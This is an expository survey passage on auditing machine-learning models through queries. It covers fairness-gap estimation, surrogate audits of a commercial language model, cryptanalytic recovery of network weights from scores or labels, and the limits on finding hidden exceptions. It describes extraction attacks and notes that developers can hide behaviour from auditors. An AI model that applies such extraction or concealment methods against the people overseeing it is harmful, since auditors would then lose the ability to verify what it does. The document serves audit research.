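Classes with more capacity left larger diameters on all three datasets. Linear models and perceptrons left very small diameters on the two larger datasets, but even they could be hard to audit on the dataset of 395 students, because a simple model can fit a large share of so few labels. Capacity was low on COMPAS, probably because many defendants share the same recorded features and a model must give all of them the same label.

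These experiments didn't include deep networks, but they show that using trees doesn't make a model easy to audit. The difficulty depends on how many labels the class can fit relative to the size of the population, and the same is true for networks. The network with 75,958 binary weights can express at most $2^{75{,}958}$ rules, so the bound that gave 2,360 random queries for depth-four trees gives about 2.1 million for this network. That is a small share of a population of 100 million but far more than the 70,000 images in MNIST.

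A company that picks its settings for accuracy may end up with a model that is easy to audit. On COMPAS and AdultIncome, the settings that predicted best on new data had low capacity, and random audits left diameters close to zero. The results for the student data were mixed. However, choosing the hardest class to audit usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, except for trees and linear models on the student data. An auditor therefore can't rely on accuracy alone to stop companies from choosing classes that are hard to audit.

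### Using what the auditor already knows

The result for all labellings applies when the auditor has no reason to exclude any of them. But a company that wants to make money from loans is unlikely to use most of them. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) defines an auditor's *prior* as the set of models that the auditor can reasonably expect for the task. A known hypothesis class is one example, and the paper studies another, the set of models that make few enough errors on labelled data the auditor collected independently.

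The relation between errors and gaps shows how much such a prior can help. Suppose the auditor knows the correct label for everyone in two groups of equal size and knows that the model mislabels at most 5% of people. The model's gap is then within $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$ of the gap in the correct labels, so the diameter is at most 0.2 before the auditor makes any queries. If the model could mislabel up to 20%, the limit would be 0.8.

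The experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also suggest that a prior is more useful for easy tasks. They used employment records and photographs of celebrities, with 100 to 5,000 labelled cases, and measured how much unfairness could go undetected when the auditor checked the model's answers against the labels. When the task was to recognize whether a person was smiling, this amount fell to zero as the number of cases grew. It stayed above zero in the other three settings, where even honest models made more errors, which the auditor had to tolerate.

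The auditor must also keep the prior private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that a company that knows exactly which models the auditor would accept can present a fair one from that set. Loans add another difficulty, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Random checks can bound the current model's error without any prior, but the auditor must still assume that later versions will be as accurate.

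### Surrogates for language models

For language models, Hartmann and colleagues consider only candidates that a smaller model can learn to imitate. Their surrogates are copies of BERT, a language model with 110 million weights. In each round, the program trains one copy to have the largest possible fairness gap and another to have the smallest, while trying to keep both copies' scores within 0.01 of every score received so far. The auditor then queries the 16 texts on which the two copies differ most, adjusting the selection to keep the mix of groups and labels close to that of the whole pool. The estimated fairness gap is the midpoint between the two copies' gaps.

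Hartmann and colleagues audited GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, as well as the hate-speech classifier with a built-in disparity. GPT-4.1-mini rated how likely it was that the subject of a short biography was a professor. The method needed 340 queries to bring the average error in the estimated gap between men and women below 0.02, while stratified random sampling needed 1,748. To bring the error below 0.05, the method needed 148 queries and stratified random sampling needed 212. For the first 100 or so queries, the method's estimates were worse than those from random sampling.

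The true gap in the biographies was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so someone who always guessed 0.03 would have been within 0.02 without querying the classifier. The query counts also come from comparing each estimate with the true gap, which a real auditor doesn't know. They would have to use the interval between the two surrogates' gaps to decide when to stop.

That interval contained the true gap in 95% to 99.9% of rounds for the hate-speech classifier, but in only 33% to 37% for GPT-4.1-mini. The misses were small, averaging about 0.01, but an auditor couldn't use the interval as a certificate. Hartmann and colleagues describe it as an "operational proxy" when the surrogate and the audited model have different designs.

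If BERT can fit the queried scores and still rank the other texts in almost any order, the real diameter of its version space is close to the maximum, for the same reason as with all labellings. Training starts from BERT's existing weights and stops after a few passes over the data, so it probably reaches only a small part of that space. This makes the interval narrow enough to be useful, but its width then depends on the training, while the real diameter for a given set of answers does not. In one version of the method, the average final width was 0.009 with eight passes and 0.139 with ten.

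Surrogates can still work well for choosing queries, since the two copies only have to disagree about informative texts. Replacing BERT with a smaller or slightly larger model made little difference in a test with three runs. The computation is substantial, at 17 to 40 seconds per query on a modern graphics processor.

A guarantee for this measure without surrogates takes many queries. The inequality that Hartmann and colleagues apply to random sampling requires more than 40,000 positive and 40,000 negative texts in each group to ensure an error below 0.02 with 95% confidence. Each of their pools held about 50,000 texts in total, so an auditor who needed that guarantee would do better to query the whole pool.

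## How much of a neural network can queries recover without counting?

Under some conditions, an auditor can work out a neural network's weights from its answers to queries, without counting the other networks that fit those answers. The auditor can then use the weights to compute the label of any input. Cryptographers developed most of these methods, because a network, like a cipher, repeatedly applies simple steps that use secret numbers.

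### Finding weights from bends

Suppose a lender's model has a single ReLU neuron and returns the score

$$f(x) = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 3),$$

where $x_1$ is an applicant's income and $x_2$ their savings, in suitable units. While the sum in brackets is negative, the score stays at zero. Once it is positive, the score rises by 4 for each unit of income and by 8 for each unit of savings. An auditor who varies the inputs gradually can find where the slope changes. The change, 4 for income and 8 for savings, shows that the second weight is twice the first, and the position of the bend then gives the constant.

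Rescaling a neuron's weights or reordering the neurons in a layer can leave the network's output unchanged. The auditor can therefore identify the weights only up to such changes, but that is enough to build a functionally equivalent network.

In a larger network, each first-layer neuron switches on or off at a flat boundary. The output is linear between boundaries, so the network is *piecewise linear*. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) explains why this also helps an auditor recover deeper layers. A second-layer neuron's boundary bends where it crosses first-layer boundaries, but it is flat when plotted against the first layer's outputs. An auditor who knows the first layer can compute those outputs, recover the second layer in the same way, and continue layer by layer. If the company returns only labels, the auditor can follow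 the border between two labels, which bends where it crosses a neuron's boundary.

All this requires inputs that can vary gradually. If a lender accepts only yes/no features, the auditor can't submit the cases in between and won't see any bends.

### Theorems for shallow networks

Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, prove that these methods can recover some networks exactly, on every possible input. For a network with $n$ inputs and one hidden layer of $w$ neurons, the number of queries is at most proportional to

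$$w\log(1/\delta) + wn.$$

$\delta$ measures how far the network is from awkward cases, such as two bends that nearly coincide. With 784 inputs and 100 neurons, $wn$ is 78,400, which is also the number of weights in the hidden layer. The auditor doesn't need to know $w$ in advance. The method fails only on a set of networks with zero volume in the space of weights, so a tiny random change to the weights almost always removes the problem.

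Daniely and Granot also give a polynomial-time method for networks with two hidden layers, under two further conditions. The first hidden layer must have no more neurons than the network has inputs, and a small change in any first-layer neuron's output must always change the network's output. The second condition holds for most networks whose second layer has at least 3.5 times as many neurons as the first.

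*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) removes the conditions on the weights for networks with one hidden layer, but guarantees only that the average squared error is small when the inputs follow a normal distribution. Earlier hardness results suggest that no polynomial-time method can do this from random examples, so being able to choose the inputs probably makes a large difference. All these theorems assume that the auditor sees the network's numerical output, not just a label.

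### Experiments with deeper networks

In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with 100,000 parameters (weights and constants) from about three million queries, but in practice their method failed beyond the third layer. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, recovered trained networks with four and six hidden layers from labels alone. The table shows their results for networks that classify MNIST handwritten digits.

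| Hidden layers | Answers | Parameters | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers of 8 neurons | Scores | 6,800 | 300 million | No relevant weight missing for 75% of inputs |
| 4 layers of 16 neurons | Labels | 13,500 | 5.3 billion | Same label on 98.5% of inputs |
| 6 layers of 16 neurons | Labels | 14,100 | 106 billion | Same label on 99.9% of inputs |

The first network shows why counting recovered weights can mislead. Liu and colleagues recovered 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output, but the missing 0.3% mattered for a quarter of the inputs they tested. Some of those weights are *unreachable*. If neuron A feeds into neuron B but is always off at the inputs where B switches, the weight between them can't be recovered from the bends at B, even though both neurons may be on for other inputs. More queries don't solve this problem. When Liu and colleagues gave their method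 the correct earlier layers and doubled the number of bends it used, the share of fully covered inputs rose only from 74.1% to 74.8%. On a wider network, with 16 neurons per layer, the attack failed at the seventh layer.

The label-only results required far more queries, and 106 billion would take more than three years at 1,000 queries per second. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random noise, which looks nothing like handwritten digits. They also left out neurons that were on for at most 1% of the noise inputs, and such a neuron could be on much more often for real digits. An auditor would therefore need to compare the recovered network with the original on fresh cases from the relevant population.

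Wider layers are harder still. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used labels alone to attack a network with 64 neurons per layer. They needed about 21 million queries to recover the first layer's weights and 1.8 billion for the second's. For both layers, this left undetermined which side of each neuron's boundary turns it on. With another 4.9 billion queries, they recovered the weights of only 26 of the 64 neurons in the third layer. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with 2.1 billion queries.

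Most of these attacks assume that the auditor knows the architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the layers, but this assumption is becoming less important. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered the architecture of every convolutional network they tested, using either scores or labels and only a few extra queries.

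Depth is a more basic obstacle. In trained networks with 20 layers, Ito and colleagues found neurons that were almost always on or almost always off, and the chance of seeing the rarest switches fell exponentially with depth. An auditor who relies on seeing every neuron switch may therefore need exponentially many queries. They instead infer the effect of a neuron that appears to be always on from the next layer. The copy then matches the original while the neuron stays on, but it may be wrong on the rare inputs that turn it off.

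Numerical precision matters too, because the methods compare outputs at nearly identical inputs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that the polynomial-time attacks have relied on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on small or simple networks. It concludes that they don't apply to larger convolutional models that use 16-bit numbers.

Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, have since overcome part of that objection. A Transformer block is one of the repeated units that make up a language model. They recovered blocks with up to 1,049,088 parameters, including blocks that ran in 16-bit arithmetic. The copies' outputs differed from the originals' by at most 0.1% in one 16-bit format and 0.8% in another. At the largest size, the attack took fewer than half as many queries as parameters, because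 each answer contained 256 numbers.

These blocks had artificial weights, and the attacker could submit any vectors and see the block's complete output. A customer of a language model submits text, which passes through dozens of blocks before the model returns text. The result therefore doesn't give an outside auditor a way to recover a deployed language model.

### An exception that queries can't find

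*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) proves that some small networks take an enormous number of queries to recover, even if the auditor sees exact scores. Such a network outputs zero unless $k$ features take particular values. If each feature has $p$ possible values, there are $p^k$ combinations, and the auditor may have to try nearly all of them.

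We can build an example with $k = 6$ features that each take one of the $p = 10$ values 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9. For each feature $x$, three neurons can detect a particular value $a$:

$$t_a(x) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a+0.1) - 20\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a) + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-0.1).$$

This sum is 1 at $x = a$ and 0 at the other nine values. One more neuron adds the six results, subtracts 5 and applies ReLU. Its output is 1 if all six features match and 0 otherwise. The network has only 19 neurons, but the matching combination could be any of $10^6$. If queries on 500,000 different combinations find no match, half of the possibilities remain. With 8-bit image pixels, which have 256 values, six features give 281 trillion combinations.

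An auditor who doesn't know which six of the 20 features matter needs more queries, but doesn't have to test each of the 38,760 possible choices separately, because every query tests one combination of values for each choice. By the same calculation as for decision trees, some set of about 24 million queries covers every combination for every choice of six features.

Looking for bends doesn't help, because the score stays flat at zero away from the matching combination. Even if the auditor can submit values between the ten allowed ones, the score is positive on only about one input in 11 million. Daniely and Granot exclude such networks by requiring the output to respond to every first-layer neuron. In the experiments, the last neuron would count as almost dead, so the attack would leave it out.

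Some questions about a network stay hard even after its weights are recovered. Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, even when both sets of weights are known. Their proof uses networks that differ only on inputs that solve a *subset-sum* problem, meaning inputs that select numbers from a given list that add up to a target. With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 and a target of 16, the networks would differ on the input that selects 3 and 13 and on the one that selects 3, 5 and 8. For long lists of large numbers, nobody knows a fast way to find such a selection or rule one out.

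Other hardness results depend on how the auditor learns or on cryptographic assumptions. Jagielski and colleagues cite a result about learners that use their data only through noisy averages. To learn a random network with yes/no inputs and outputs, such a learner needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the network's depth. Gradient descent learns this way, so training a surrogate with it could require very many queries when the network is deep. The result doesn't apply to methods that look for bends.

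A large enough network can also compute a cipher that gives each input a label that looks like the result of a coin toss. If the cipher is secure, no efficient program can do noticeably better than guessing at the label of an input it hasn't queried, however it chooses its queries. Cryptographers have used similar assumptions to show that a developer can hide behaviour in a classifier so that no efficient auditor can find it through queries.

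### Readable surrogates

An auditor who can't recover the network may settle for a simpler rule that imitates it. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) build such a rule as a decision tree. They first estimate how the inputs are distributed. At each leaf of the growing tree, they generate new inputs that reach that leaf, query the black box on them and use the labels to choose the next test. Ordinary training runs short of examples deep in the tree, but this method can generate as many as it needs.

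They compared their trees with those from CART, a standard method, on networks trained on three small medical datasets. The figures are F1 scores, which account for both missed positives and false alarms and equal 1 when a tree agrees perfectly with the network.

| Dataset | Patients | Bastani and colleagues' method | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
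| Prostate cancer | 97 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

Bastani and colleagues also prove that, with enough samples, the extracted tree almost always agrees with the tree the same greedy method would build from unlimited data. But that tree may be a poor imitation of the network. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have either an income or savings but not both. Half of all applicants have an income and, independently, 60% have savings. The best tree with one test uses income, and it is wrong about 40% of applicants. More samples would only make the auditor more certain of getting that tree. A second level of tests would fix this example, but a tree may need far more tests than anyone can read to imitate a network.

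Two audits of the same model can also produce different trees. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly extracted trees from a diabetes-risk model, using 20,000 samples, two trees had the same test at 67% of corresponding nodes on average. Such trees may still give nearly the same labels, but an auditor shouldn't assume that the model uses the tests in any one of them.

For a language model that classifies text, the auditor must first choose the features that the tree can test, such as whether a loan application mentions a steady job. Two applications can have the same features and still get different labels because of their wording. If the model approves 90% of the applications that share the same features, any tree over those features mislabels at least 10% of them, however many queries the auditor makes. A tree with low error may still be a useful summary, but the auditor has to measure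 that error on complete texts.

The surrogate can also be a list of rules or, for sequences, a *finite automaton*, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads each symbol. The auditor can test either kind with the same 299 random checks as any other candidate fixed in advance. Passing them gives a probably approximately correct guarantee, which limits the average disagreement with the network but doesn't rule out rare exceptions.

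Suppose a model approves every six-digit code except one. A surrogate that approves every code is wrong about one in a million and has a 99.97% chance of passing all 299 checks. An auditor would need about three million random checks to find the exception with 95% probability, but at most a million if they tried each code once.

Restricting the surrogate to small automata doesn't help, because an automaton with eight states can express the exception. Seven states record how many digits have matched so far, from zero to six, and the eighth records a mismatch. Even an auditor who knows the model is an automaton of this size may need a million queries, as with the lender that approves at most one profile.

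### What smoothness adds

A limit on how fast the score can change would rule out some hidden exceptions. Suppose a lender approves applicants with a positive score $s(x)$, and the auditor knows a number $L$ for which

$$|s(x) - s(x')| \le L \cdot \mathrm{distance}(x, x').$$

If $L = 1$ and an applicant's score is 0.3, every applicant less than 0.3 away also has a positive score. One query therefore determines the label of every input in a ball around the queried input. The hidden exception in the 19-neuron network would be impossible with $L = 1$, because its score rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1.

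The auditor needs enough balls to cover every possible input. In the table, each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and each ball has radius 0.1. The second column defines the distance between two applicants as their largest difference in any one feature, so each "ball" is a cube with sides of 0.2, and covering the space takes exactly $5^n$ of them for $n$ features. The third column uses straight-line distance and divides the volume of the space by the volume of one ball. The true number is higher because balls have to overlap to leave no gaps.

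| Features | Largest difference in one feature | Straight-line distance, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 32 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 19,000 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 3.9 billion |
| 20 | 95 trillion | $3.9 \times 10^{21}$ |

For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, even the smaller count is about $10^{548}$.

Even a complete grid of queries leaves some labels unsettled, because the ball around a query shrinks as the query's score approaches the cut-off at zero. If every input is within distance $r$ of a query, the auditor can certify the label of every input whose score is more than $2Lr$ from zero. The query nearest such an input has a score more than $Lr$ from zero, so its ball is large enough to include the input. With $L = 1$ and $r = 0.1$, the labels of inputs with scores between −0.2 and 0.2 may remain unsettled.

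An auditor who cares about real applicants can query realistic cases instead of covering the whole space. Jagielski and colleagues note that real data tend to lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are features. The auditor can then draw fresh applicants and check, without further queries, whether each one falls inside a ball where an earlier query has settled the label. If 299 applicants are drawn and all of them do, the auditor can be 95% confident that the certified labels cover at least 99% of the population. The auditor can also tell any individual applicant whether the certificate applies to them.

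Smoothness is much less useful when the auditor sees only labels. If the auditor sees "approve" but not the score, the applicant could be just above the cut-off, so the ball might have a radius near zero. Ashtiani and colleagues show that a more tolerant definition of robustness to small changes lets an auditor certify more classes of rules from labels, but that some simple classes remain impossible to certify.

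The auditor also needs to know $L$, and queries can't establish it, because the score could rise and fall steeply between two queried inputs. Someone with the weights can calculate an upper limit on $L$ by finding the most that each layer can stretch a distance and multiplying those factors together. But if each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the limit is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and a score of 1 settles the label only within a distance of about 0.001. The auditor would have to trust the company's calculation or get the weights to check it.
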